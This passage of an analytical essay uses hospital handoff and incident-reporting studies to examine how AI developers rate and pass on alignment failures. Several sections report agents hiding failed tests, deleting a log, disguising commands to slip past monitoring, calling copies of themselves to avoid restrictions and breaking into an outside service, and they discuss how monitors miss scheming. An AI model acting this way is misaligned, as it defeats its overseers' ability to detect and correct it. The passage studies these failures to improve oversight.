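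At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted for another six months at the same time of year as the first count. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by errors, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. The doctors included more of the key information in both spoken and written handoffs, and spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

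AHRQ PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, a US government summary of the study, says the study established I-PASS as the "gold standard" for clinical handoffs. There is good reason to credit the programme. Unpreventable injuries stayed at about 3 per 100 admissions, as would be expected if the improvement came from better communication rather than healthier patients. The two doctors who classified each suspected error did not know whether it occurred before or after the change.

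The study had no comparison group. Every hospital got the programme, so anything else that made these wards safer over the same period would look like an effect of the programme. The hospitals started at three different times, which makes a single outside cause less likely but does not rule out local ones. The nurses who searched the records for errors also knew which period they were looking at, and the doctors could only classify what the nurses had found. Starmer and colleagues accept that their design can't definitively establish cause and effect, though they think the programme is the most likely explanation.

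The results for individual hospitals give another reason for caution. Errors at one hospital fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction is about 17% instead of 23%. At two others, the error rate rose slightly, although handoffs had improved at all nine. Errors in taking medical histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, so complete a drop that the nurses may have started recording these errors differently. Medication errors, the largest category, barely changed.

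*Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020) tested a Spanish version with a stronger design in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. In this stepped-wedge trial, every unit began without the programme and adopted it at a different time, so the researchers could compare units that had it with units still waiting. According to CN-Healthcare's summary of the trial (2021), staff covered significantly more of the required items in speech and writing, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both before and after. Staff also didn't think communication had improved.

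The trial's margin of error runs from a 26% reduction in these events to a 34% increase, so a moderate benefit is still possible, although the 30% reduction in the North American study falls just outside that range. Intensive care may leave less room for improvement, because staff watch patients so closely that they can recover what a handoff missed. The Argentine units may also have had a problem that a checklist does not fix. Before the trial, people had complained that senior staff found it hard to accept dissent, and a junior doctor can complete every heading on a checklist without persuading a superior to worry.

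The two studies give AI developers good reason to think that a standard structure makes handoffs more complete, and weaker reason to think that more complete handoffs prevent harm. I-PASS puts severity first, which is a sensible way to address the loss of urgency. But the researchers scored whether a handoff included a severity assessment, not whether the assessment was right or whether the next doctor believed it. Standard forms could also do harm if they replace conversation, since people may then ask fewer questions and pay less attention to anything unusual.

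### The SAFE Loop

I-PASS is about patients, whom someone will be treating in any case. An incident report is closer to an AI finding, because its reader may do nothing. At Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital in Los Angeles, Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, tried to improve both what nurses report and what happens to the reports afterwards. Their method has six parts:

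1. Nurses say which safety problems on their ward worry them.
2. The ward chooses one of these as its "Target Event".
3. Nurses learn to write fuller reports, including the conditions that contributed to the event, such as noise, broken equipment or too many tasks at once.
4. For a set period, the team reminds them to report the Target Event.
5. Investigators follow a standard procedure that combines the reports with interviews and outside information.
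6. The nurses hear what the investigators found and what the ward will change.

In an early test on two wards in 2019, reports rose from four a week to ten, and the share describing near misses rose from 6% to 47%. But the team was visiting every week and asking for near misses, so the result mainly shows that nurses will report them when someone shows an interest.

The later pilot, on a single ward, had less encouraging results for written reports. Its Target Event was giving the wrong drug, or a drug to the wrong patient, when using an automated medicine cabinet. Over six months, nurses filed 41 medication reports, down from 48 in the previous six months, and reports about the cabinet fell from 18 to eight. The training was meant to produce more detail about contributing conditions, but the number of contributing factors per report fell from about 1.1 to just under 1, while the average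 time to write a report rose from 10 minutes to 15.5. The ward also went from 26 full-time nurses to 59 during the pilot, so many of those writing reports may not have been there when the training began. Seferian and colleagues did not design the pilot to measure effectiveness, so these figures do not prove that the training failed.

The investigators identified 21 factors that contributed to the Target Event. Seventeen came up only in interviews, three in both interviews and reports, and one only in a report. This gap is somewhat exaggerated because there were ten interviews and only four relevant reports. But the interviews also let investigators ask follow-up questions, and nurses talking in groups of two or three prompted one another. Seferian and colleagues also suspect that nurses preferred to tell a neutral outsider about sensitive matters rather than write them down for their supervisors.

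Nurses mentioned interruptions at the cabinet, which stood in an open area near the nurses' station, more than any other factor. Interruptions were so common that nobody had thought to report them, much as NASA had grown used to damaged seals. In response, the ward put up a "quiet zone" sign and had non-urgent calls wait until the morning medicines were done. In the deleted-log example, the equivalent would be a fifteen-minute call between the triager and the evaluator. She would probably have mentioned the pattern in the ordinary runs, which the form had no box for.

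The SAFE Loop is limited as a model for new AI failures because its criteria for choosing a Target Event exclude failures that nobody has seen before. The team wanted an event that happened at least once a month or so and that nurses could easily recognise. Those criteria make sense for a ward that wants to fix something within a few months.

*Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for a trial that randomly assigned 20 nursing units at Cedars-Sinai to either the SAFE Loop or the existing reporting system. The trial measures how nurses report, what they think of reporting, and how often medication errors of the targeted kinds occur. The error rate matters most, because a rise in reports could mean either more openness or more errors. Seferian and colleagues know of no earlier randomised trial of a way to improve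 hospital incident reporting. Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, lists the trial as past its expected completion date, and no results appear to be out yet. The *Journal of Patient Safety* published the pilot in March 2026 (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2026).

Even a clear success wouldn't show whether the improvement came from better reports, better investigations or the extra attention, because the trial compares the whole package with the usual system. Staff in one hospital also move between units and talk to each other, so some of the method may spread to the comparison units.

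### Testing whether significance survives

Testing whether unfamiliar failures lose more of their significance would require cases that are equally serious but differ in familiarity. The last person in the chain would also have to report how serious each case is, as well as what happened. None of the experiments above met both requirements. Dowding varied whether information was expected and Lee varied whether the speaker sounded worried, but both mainly measured whether facts got through.

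The experiment would also need a group of readers who see all the original evidence. Suppose these readers rate both a familiar and an unfamiliar failure 8 out of 10 for seriousness, while readers at the end of a chain rate them 7 and 4. The chain has then lowered the familiar failure's rating by one point and the unfamiliar failure's by four, so the extra loss for the unfamiliar failure is three points. Without the first group, the rating of 4 might only mean that people think the unfamiliar failure is less serious however they hear about it.

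A simulation at the University Hospitals of Geneva would be a good starting point for an experiment. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, each of thirty doctors received a handoff of four patients and then worked a shift with access to the medical records. During the shift a nurse phoned four times, and only two of the calls were about those patients. The doctor then had to leave early and hand over six patients to a colleague. Much like a triager, the doctor received new cases before finishing the old ones. In a new version, one of the six patients could have a serious but unfamiliar problem, and the colleague could rate how urgent each case was. The ratings should be free to go up as well as down, because a handoff can also help. Friesen and colleagues note that in emergency departments, a second clinician sometimes spots a problem that the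 first one missed.

Language models now occupy some of these middle positions, as when monitors flag transcripts for human reviewers. All the experiments above used people, so their retention rates can't be reliably applied to models. A model can take in a whole transcript at once and doesn't have to remember it through a busy shift, but it may still leave out an odd detail because its instructions don't mark it as important.

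The experiment would at least cost little if models wrote the summaries. A developer could run the deleted-log transcripts through several hundred chains of three summaries each and count how often the final summary still mentions the pattern in the ordinary runs. It could then test changes one at a time, such as asking each model to list what it found surprising or attaching the original transcripts to every summary. People should still give the final severity ratings, because a model might overlook the same details as the models that wrote the summaries.

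## How far raters agree on severity

If a finding's severity rating falls between the first team and the last, evidence may have been lost on the way, or the last rater may be more lenient. Telling these apart requires knowing how much ratings differ when everyone sees the same record. Researchers have measured this in hospitals and software security by asking many people to rate the same events.

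### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of cases on which raters agree is misleading when most cases are minor. Two triagers who each labelled 94% of findings "minor" at random would still agree about 89% of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Here are two invented queues of 100 findings, each rated by two triagers:

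| | Many serious findings | Few serious findings |
|---|---|---|
| Both say serious | 46 | 2 |
| Only the first says serious | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says serious | 4 | 4 |
| Both say minor | 46 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the second queue, ten findings received a serious rating from at least one triager, but the triagers agreed on only two of those. When serious failures are rare, a developer's queue looks like this one.

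Real ratings can look even worse. For *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors reviewed prisoners' medical records. They agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12, because chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement.

By convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", but either may still be too low for deciding which findings to close. Basic kappa also counts a disagreement between neighbouring severity levels the same as one between harmless and fatal, and it can't show which rater was right.

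### Hospital harm scales

The standard severity scheme for medication errors is an index from NCC MERP, a US council, that classifies each error by its outcome. In *NCC MERP Definition of medication error severity*, Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, B covers errors that never reached the patient, and C and D cover errors that reached the patient but did no harm. Categories from E upwards cover increasingly serious harm.

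In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (Forrey and colleagues, 2007), 101 users of a medication-error database sorted 27 scenarios into the nine categories, with a kappa of 0.61. Some participants had only the index and others also had a step-by-step procedure, on paper or on a computer, but the procedures made no difference. Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74. Part of that rise is automatic, because merging neighbouring categories hides any disagreement between raters who chose different ones.

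General harm scales have done somewhat worse. Williams and colleagues (2015), in *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales*, tested two versions of a US government health agency's scale on hospital quality and safety managers. With either version, fewer than 60% of the managers chose the same level in three of the nine scenarios. Kappa was 0.51 for the older version and 0.47 for the newer one, or 0.58 among more experienced raters. Managers had trouble telling "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm" in the older version, and moderate harm from mild or severe harm in the newer one. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) also found relatively poor agreement when nurses used this agency's definitions.

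People can disagree on whether an incident occurred before they consider its severity. *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports* (Wang, Coiera and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 446 staff from seven hospitals watched 14 videos of possible falls. For five of the videos, they reached no consensus on whether the patient had fallen. Triagers will probably also struggle to agree on what counts as "concealment".

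All these raters could base their ratings on an actual outcome. The NCC MERP index rates errors by outcome, so it puts a lethal dose that a nurse catches at the bedside in Category B, below an error that causes a mild rash needing treatment. This is a reasonable way to count injuries, but it does not measure how dangerous an error was. To rate a near miss by what could have happened, raters have to imagine what the dose would have done to the patient, and different people will imagine different things. When three health professionals classified medication events among children in hospital, they agreed least on events that could have injured a child but had not, with a kappa of 0.20. However, they were classifying the type of event, not how severe it could have been.

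Some hospitals use the severity assessment code, which Wang and colleagues describe as combining how severe an incident is with how likely it is to happen again. For the deleted log, the likelihood is easy to rate because the evaluator has already counted three cases in 400 runs, but it is harder to decide how bad it would be if the agent hid a failure in a program that mattered.

### Bug reports and security flaws

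The person who reports a software bug usually chooses its severity label, and that label stays the same through triage and repair more than 90% of the time. In *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) compared the severity labels on duplicate bug reports in three open-source projects. Reports of the same bug should have the same severity, but 28.9% of the duplicate reports for OpenOffice belonged to a group with conflicting labels, as did 36.6% for Mozilla and 50.8% for Eclipse. The paper's headline figure of 51% is for Eclipse alone. The researchers checked 437 of the conflicting groups by hand and found that 95% described a single problem. Sometimes the same person had reported a bug twice and given it different labels.

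These percentages slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because one dissenting label makes every report in its group count as inconsistent. Tian and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and got values from 0.54 to 0.68. They excluded reports labelled "normal" because some reporters choose that label without thinking, so the results cover only reports given another label.

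Duplicate reports also exist only for bugs that several people run into. A failure that appears once in 133 runs may be reported and rated only once, so nobody can see whether a second person would have rated it differently.

Security flaws have a more elaborate scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attack requires the victim to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score is meant to be the same whoever does the rating. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS to score four flaws each. One question, called "scope", is whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. For each flaw on which the researchers examined this question, about 60% of participants gave one answer and 40% the other.

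Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Raters can also choose the result first, even when they have to use a formula. One participant admitted to arbitrarily answering that the attacker would need physical access, to force a low score.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% gave at least one flaw a different severity level. So a flaw's rating could change between two teams even if the same person scored it for both.

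The ratings varied most for a missing browser protection. Its absence makes one kind of attack easier but does no damage by itself, so its severity under the CVSS rules should be "none". Only 7.1% of participants gave it that rating, and most apparently rated what the weakness could contribute to. Rating an agent that hides failed tests raises a similar problem, because concealment does the most damage when something else has gone wrong.

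### Severity scales for AI failures

AI developers have borrowed a good deal from security. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems, as it stood in late 2024, covers attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the model will read. A flaw is Critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and Important if the user first has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls the flaw a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately.

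Every row in the classification involves an attacker. Nobody attacked the agent that deleted the log, so a triager would find no severity level for that failure. Microsoft reserves the right to classify failures the classification leaves out, but then the rating depends on one person's discretion, which a scale is supposed to limit.

Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, also assumes an attacker. The rater scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can use it, and how easily they can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0 however well it works, so the same model behaviour can fall from a high level to 0 once other tools offer the same help.

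Under another rule in the draft, which developers could apply to alignment failures, reviewers may raise the calculated level if they think the score understates the danger, but may never lower it. This would prevent one common form of downgrading, in which a later reviewer overrules the score. It can't help if the first rater underestimates one of the four parts, or picks the answers that produce a low total, as the CVSS user did.

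OpenAI's severity levels for its internal coding agents depend more on what the model was trying to do. In March 2026 the company described a monitoring system that covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and every tool it used. OpenAI sent the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It reported about 1,000 conversations of moderate severity, many from deliberate testing, and none at the top level. OpenAI reserves that level for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately pursues a hidden goal.

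A scale based on intent can include failures that no attacker caused, which Microsoft's tables leave out. But it also requires raters to agree on motive, and they may not, even with the same transcript. In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent had received hundreds of automated messages asking for the time. It began replying with instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection. Some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the messages stop, while another pointed out that deleting the keys would not have stopped them. They all accepted the same account of what the agent did, but a confused agent and one attacking its user would belong at different levels.

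### Zero cases at the top level

OpenAI's count of zero is some evidence that its agents did not often scheme visibly. The monitor had access to their reasoning, and it had flagged every case that employees reported independently, plus others they had missed. It detected agents disguising commands to get past monitoring and calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions. A monitor that detects such behaviour would probably also detect a plan written out in plain language.

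How much a count of zero rules out depends on how many cases the monitor would miss. Suppose it reads a million conversations and finds no scheming. If it never misses a case, the true rate is probably below three in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it catches only one case in five, the limit rises to 15 in a million. Both limits assume that the unread conversations are like the others. At OpenAI, the unread 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups, where agents may well do more unusual things.

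Some of the 1,000 cases rated moderate could also be top-level. If raters recognise a top-level case only half the time, three real cases will produce a count of zero one time in eight. If they recognise one in five, five real cases will produce a count of zero about a third of the time. Scheming is especially easy to underrate because a single conversation may contain only one step of it, which may look like an agent taking a shortcut.

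OpenAI said it had seen no sign of motives beyond the original task. That eases concerns about motives such as self-preservation, but an agent that pursues a task relentlessly can still do serious damage. The count of zero covered only the models then in use, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. A developer could make such a count more informative by planting transcripts of known scheming in the queue and publishing how many were rated at the top severity level.

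### People and machine graders

Using a model as the first rater raises the question of how well its ratings match people's. Tian and colleagues trained a program on past bug reports and found "77–86 % agreement with human-assigned severity labels". That figure is the program's agreement with people divided by people's agreement with one another. For OpenOffice, these were 0.415 and 0.538, which gives 77%. People were not very consistent with one another, and the program was nearly as consistent with them.

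Wang and colleagues trained a program to sort hospital reports into four levels of risk. They tested it on realistic mixtures in which fewer than 1% of the reports were extreme risk. The program found about 83% of those reports, but only 7% to 11% of the reports it labelled extreme risk actually were. It also confused high risk with medium risk.

Both programs mainly counted words and are far simpler than the language models that now read transcripts, so their error rates don't indicate how well those models perform. But it is still hard to find a reliable standard for testing newer graders. Wang and colleagues used severity ratings checked by local managers as the correct answers. People checking ratings of scheming may disagree as much as OpenAI and its readers did about the agent and the login keys. A model could match their labels closely by learning to make the same mistakes.

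OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, over each conversation. Disagreement between them could help pick out cases for people to read, although models trained in similar ways may share blind spots.

### Whether disagreement lowers ratings

Ratings vary, but for downgrading it also matters whether second ratings tend to be lower than first ones. The repeat ratings that Wunder and colleagues collected are a fairly clean test of this, because the same people scored the same flaws with no new information. Of 118 ratings, 67 stayed at the same level, 24 went down and 27 went up, which shows variation but no sign of a tendency to go down.

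The results look more one-sided when a different person does the second rating. In *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026) had a panel of seven experts rate 47 errors from Finnish intensive care units that local head nurses had already classified. Kappa between the panel and the nurses was 0.34. The experts agreed with the nurses on 25 errors, rated 13 higher and six lower, and assigned a level to three that the nurses had marked as unknown. These counts don't support the paper's statement that the experts gave most of the errors a higher severity.

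The experts raised 13 of the nurses' harm ratings and lowered six, but this is weak evidence that the nurses underrated harm. The researchers deliberately included errors for which the nurses had recorded no harm but the original report described consequences for the patient. Eight of the 13 raised ratings started at "no harm" and could not have been lowered. Among the errors that the nurses had rated as harmful, the experts raised five ratings and lowered six.

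*Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* found that 107 of 388 "no harm" reports described physical or psychological harm, which is a good reason to reread such reports. But the sample contained only "no harm" reports, so the study couldn't show how often people had rated harm too high.

*Getting the whole story* compared staff reports with patients' complaints about the same events, and patients rated the harm as more severe in 59.6% of them. Patients described 78 events as causing major harm or death, and staff had recorded 69.2% of these as a near miss, no harm or low harm, including some in which the patient had died or had permanent disabilities. Patients and staff differed in what they knew as well as in how they judged it, because patients sometimes knew about lasting harm that the staff reports did not mention. People who complain are also more likely than other patients to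 think that something serious happened.

The prison study most closely resembles a handoff between two teams. The research team reviewed 335 of the family doctors' cases and agreed with the doctors on 69%. Where they differed, the doctors had often proposed that a patient was harmed, while the researchers saw poor care that caused no harm. Here the second team did tend to give the milder judgement, but the researchers may have been right, in which case their lower ratings would not count as downgrading.

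Wang and colleagues write that staff often hesitate to give high severity ratings, but they did not test this themselves. None of these studies settles whether passing findings between teams lowers their severity ratings. They also do not compare new failures with equally severe familiar ones, the comparison that matters most for alignment failures.

Scatter in severity ratings can cause losses even when no one favours low ratings. Suppose a monitor sorts 100 serious findings and 900 minor ones by severity and gets 10% of each kind wrong. The upper pile then holds 90 serious and 90 minor findings, and the lower pile holds 10 serious and 810 minor ones. People then check only the upper pile, with the same error rate, and move 81 minor and 9 serious findings down. The share of serious findings in the upper pile rises from half to 90%, but the number of serious findings in the lower pile also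 rises, from 10 to 19.

OpenAI's arrangement could have this effect, because its reviewers see the more severe cases and may never see a serious one that the monitor rated low. The remedy is to check some low ratings too. In the example, the lower pile starts with one serious finding in every 82, so a reviewer who read 82 at random would find about one.

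## What hospital incident records show

The raters in those studies all started with an existing written account, but much of the harm to hospital patients is never reported. Even when a nurse reports an event, the report may not explain the cause, staff may not have time to investigate, and an investigation may not lead to any change. Researchers have measured how much is lost at each of these steps, though rarely at the same hospitals.

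### From harm to report

The fullest measurement of the first step is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG). About a million people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, left hospital in October 2008, and the office took a random sample of 780. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and doctors then read the 420 cases flagged by the screening and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The office asked the hospitals whether each event was in any of their incident reporting systems, the databases where staff record things that go wrong, and got answers about 293.

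The hospitals had captured 40 of the 293 events, or about 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. *Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) mentions a similar comparison in one Canadian province, where reporting systems contained 15% of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts.

Not all of the unreported 86% were failures. Treatment can harm patients even when staff do everything right, and a known side effect of a drug the patient needed may not require a fix. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025; CMS is the agency that runs Medicare) found that better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm events in a later sample. The hospitals in the first study also responded about two years after the events and may have failed to find some reports.

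Administrators thought staff would not have recognised 62% of all the events as reportable. The usual reasons were that nobody had made an obvious error, or that the harm was slight or an expected side effect. In some cases, the reason was that such events happened all the time. Another 25% were of kinds that staff normally do report.

Many of the missing events were so familiar that staff no longer saw them as incidents, which partly contradicts the idea that unfamiliar failures are the most likely to disappear. Staff had reported all five falls that injured a patient, but only one of 17 catheter-related problems and none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Doctors know all these complications well, but a fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, while fluid can build up gradually without anyone seeing something go wrong.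 Some administrators worried that under-reporting steers prevention towards falls and away from slower harms such as blood clots. The deleted-log failure is more like excess fluid than a fall, because its most worrying feature shows up only when someone compares many runs.

In 2025 the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, on patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals gave OIG information about 266 harm events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had missed 49% of these events, and OIG could not tell whether they had missed another 16%.

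| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events the hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Events the hospitals had captured | 40 | 94 |
| Events they investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Events that led to a change | 5 of 40 | 11 of those 17 |

The office sees an improvement, but the follow-up explicitly counted events caught by surveillance as well as by incident reports. Hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). The improvement may therefore come more from methods that do not depend on someone filing a report than from a greater willingness to file one. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm in either study.

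### What the reports contain

HHS OIG also asked for the paperwork on the 40 reported events from 2008. For 21 of them, the hospital had not kept the full report and often had little more than the type of event and its date. The other 19 reports all gave the date, place and category, but only 10 described what contributed to the event, which several administrators considered the most useful part.

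According to Seferian and colleagues, 32–65% of hospital reports reveal actionable insights into unsafe working conditions. They cite four studies, including one about surgery, one about older patients moving between places of care, and two by Teryl Nuckols and colleagues that used reports from two US hospitals. AHRQ PSNet reports that in one study based at two hospitals, a third of the written accounts gave too little detail to show whether the event was preventable or what had contributed to it. That leaves about two-thirds usable, close to the top of the 32–65% range.

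The share of reports that give contributing factors also depends on who fills them in. *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* has a much higher figure, with contributing factors given for 79.6% of 461 reports. In that study, the person handling the report seems to have been responsible for recording these factors and could consider the circumstances first. A report may also lack detail because the witness didn't know the cause, not because information was lost in transmission, although the SAFE Loop interviews showed that witnesses often do know.

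Detail can also disappear after a report arrives. Hewitt and colleagues describe earlier research at a UK hospital where a central risk department sometimes assessed reports only briefly, putting management's record-keeping ahead of the reporter's account. The evaluator's finding lost detail in a similar way when it became "file handling".

### Who reads them

Between April and June 2015, the national reporting system for England and Wales received 492,526 incident reports, 15.8% more than a year earlier. Wang and colleagues cite this figure to show that people can no longer keep up by reading reports one at a time. At five minutes each, reading that quarter's reports would take about 41,000 hours, or about 84 people working full time for the quarter.

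Most incident reports do not need close attention. At the hospital in *Extracting Safety-II Factors From an Incident Reporting System by Text Analysis*, 88% of 17,231 reports fell into the two lowest incident levels. Nurses wrote 89% of them and physicians 3%. In a 2001 sample from two US hospitals, nurses filed 89% of reports and physicians 1.9%, according to *Hospital incident reporting systems often miss physician high-risk procedure and prescribing errors*. Those hospitals' systems captured many falls and mistakes in giving drugs but often missed physicians' errors in prescribing and in risky procedures. A large collection of reports can have the same gaps as a small one if the same people write nearly all of them.

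Someone then has to decide where each report goes. At Cedars-Sinai, a clinical reviewer classifies the event, rates the harm, works out which ward it came from and sends high-risk events to the relevant leaders. All of these decisions depend on one reading of the report. Categories can also be too broad to help the next person find similar cases. Wang and colleagues mention a US system in which 25% of reports were labeled "miscellaneous" or "other", so anyone searching under those labels for earlier examples of a new problem would have to read a quarter of the database.

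Separate databases cause a further delay. Of the 40 events that HHS OIG traced, 11 had gone into departmental systems such as infection logs. Hospital-wide safety staff mostly learned of them later, from summaries. In one case, a nurse recorded a pressure ulcer in a wound log, but the safety staff couldn't see it until a summary arrived at the end of the month. Until then, nobody outside the department could have connected it with a similar event elsewhere.

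### From investigation to change

Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events but not the other 12, which they suspected were isolated incidents and unlikely to recur. This is a sensible way to save effort when a hospital knows roughly how often a kind of event happens, but it works badly for a new kind of failure, because the first case always looks isolated. A hospital can wait for a second case, but someone then has to recognise that the two are alike, and they will have little to compare if the archive keeps only the type and date.

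Only five of the 40 reports led to a change in policy or practice. In most other cases, the hospital reviewed the event and decided it did not reflect a wider problem. Some of those decisions were probably right, since a hospital that already has special mattresses and rules for turning patients will still see some pressure ulcers, and another rule may not help. But the people who decided whether the hospital had a systemic problem also ran its safety work, and HHS OIG did not check their conclusions.

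A *root cause analysis* is a structured investigation that tries to work back from an event to the conditions that produced it. Its value depends on what the hospital does with the result. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) criticises the search for a single root cause and the poorly designed fixes that often follow. Some fixes rely on people more than others. A connector that does not fit the wrong tube protects the patient even when the nurse is tired, while training and reminders work only if the nurse remembers them. In the 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's examples of changes are training staff and watching more closely for similar events. Both can be useful, but neither removes the hazard. The same is true when an AI developer adds "do not delete logs" to an agent's instructions.

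Fewer than half of the hospitals in a US survey said that reporting led to immediate action or an improvement project, according to PSQH's *The Link Between Transparency and Patient Safety*. The survey also found that hospitals shared reports with senior administrators and the heads of nursing and medicine no more widely in 2009 than in 2005.

Findings also get lost when hospitals have to report them to outside authorities. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the 2018 sample, federal or state rules required them to report 15, and they reported five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. In another case, staff did not report an infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's doctors determined that it had developed more than three days after admission. The staff had put the infection in a less serious category that the reporting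 rules did not cover, though there is no sign that they meant to hide anything.

The person who filed the original report seldom hears about any of this. Seferian and colleagues describe feedback to reporters as rare, and *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) lists weak feedback among the main gaps in the 15 studies it covers. People usually defend feedback as a way to encourage more reports, but it also lets the reporter dispute a wrong decision.

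### One reporting system in two divisions

Hewitt and colleagues interviewed 85 staff at a teaching hospital in Ontario to find out why two divisions got such different results from the same electronic reporting system. In general medicine, one of the two, nurses wrote most of the reports, usually after a fall or a medication error. A nurse leader investigated alone and might take the nurse aside for a "teachable moment". Staff could not clearly trace improvements to reports.

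In obstetrics and newborn care, staff from several professions filed reports, including reports of near misses and poor communication. A nurse leader also investigated incidents here, but others then took part, as shown in *Comparison of the incident reporting process in GIM and OBS/NEO*, a table from the same study. A physician judged whether the harm had been preventable, a multiprofessional committee screened the case, and a larger committee considered policy questions. Staff could link specific changes to specific reports, and they received feedback in more than one way.

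More people handled the obstetrics reports than the general medicine reports, yet the obstetrics reports had more effect. Williamson's formula would predict the opposite if every handoff lost the same share. The extra people may have helped because each had a specific question to answer, and because a committee with members from every profession could take responsibility for a problem that involved several of them. A nurse leader working alone can retrain a nurse but probably cannot change how physicians prescribe.

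The comparison does not show that ownership caused the difference. Hewitt and colleagues chose these divisions because early conversations suggested they used the system differently. They attribute the contrast to the influence of lawsuits on practice, whether the professions trained together, and whether staff or management had introduced the system. They relied on interviews and did not measure whether patients in either division became safer.

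### How ranking by harm buries near misses

Hospitals use the harm to the patient to decide what to investigate first, and severe harm may automatically alert a response team. Many staff also use harm to decide whether to report an incident at all. In general medicine at the Ontario hospital, the outcome largely determined whether anyone wrote a report, although official policy was to report near misses too. Nurses interviewed for *Patient Safety Culture* said they did not report mistakes that had no consequences for the patient. Several hospitals required staff to disclose harm only when it led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

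A nurse may therefore decide that a near miss is not worth reporting, and if it is reported, a triager may still put it at the bottom of the queue. A ranking by actual harm, such as the NCC MERP index, puts ten mild rashes above ten lethal doses that nurses caught in time. But if each dose had a 5% chance of getting past the nurse, there was about a 40% chance that at least one patient would die.

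Ranking by harm may also send investigators to the less informative reports. According to AHRQ PSNet, Nuckols's research found that reports focused on errors gave details about causes much more often than reports focused on harm to patients. AHRQ PSNet also describes a comparison in which half the reports covered only what staff had done, and these were more useful than the ones that covered only the outcome. Fear of blame may be part of the reason, since a nurse can describe her own error more freely when nobody got hurt.

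There are still good reasons to look at harm first. An injured patient is owed an explanation, and a death proves that a hazard can kill, whereas the 5% in the example is a guess on which raters could easily disagree. The case for near misses also assumes that they have the same causes as harmful events, which will not always be true, since a caught error is also evidence that the check works. A hospital could reasonably investigate every death and still set aside some time for near misses, which would nearly always be passed over if both were in one queue.

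### More reports or more investigations

Carl Macrae argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals collect too many reports and investigate too few. Seferian and colleagues similarly write that hospitals have concentrated on gathering and classifying reports, while other high-risk industries aim for systematic investigation, prompt action and feedback. Outside inspectors do little to correct this. Officials from the three organisations that accredited most US hospitals told HHS OIG that their inspectors were unlikely to examine how well a reporting system worked unless they found another sign of trouble.

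Hospitals cannot investigate events they do not know about, and staff had not reported 16 of the 18 worst events in the 2008 sample. Collecting several reports can also reveal problems that a single report does not. Three of the five changes that hospitals made came from reviews of many events.

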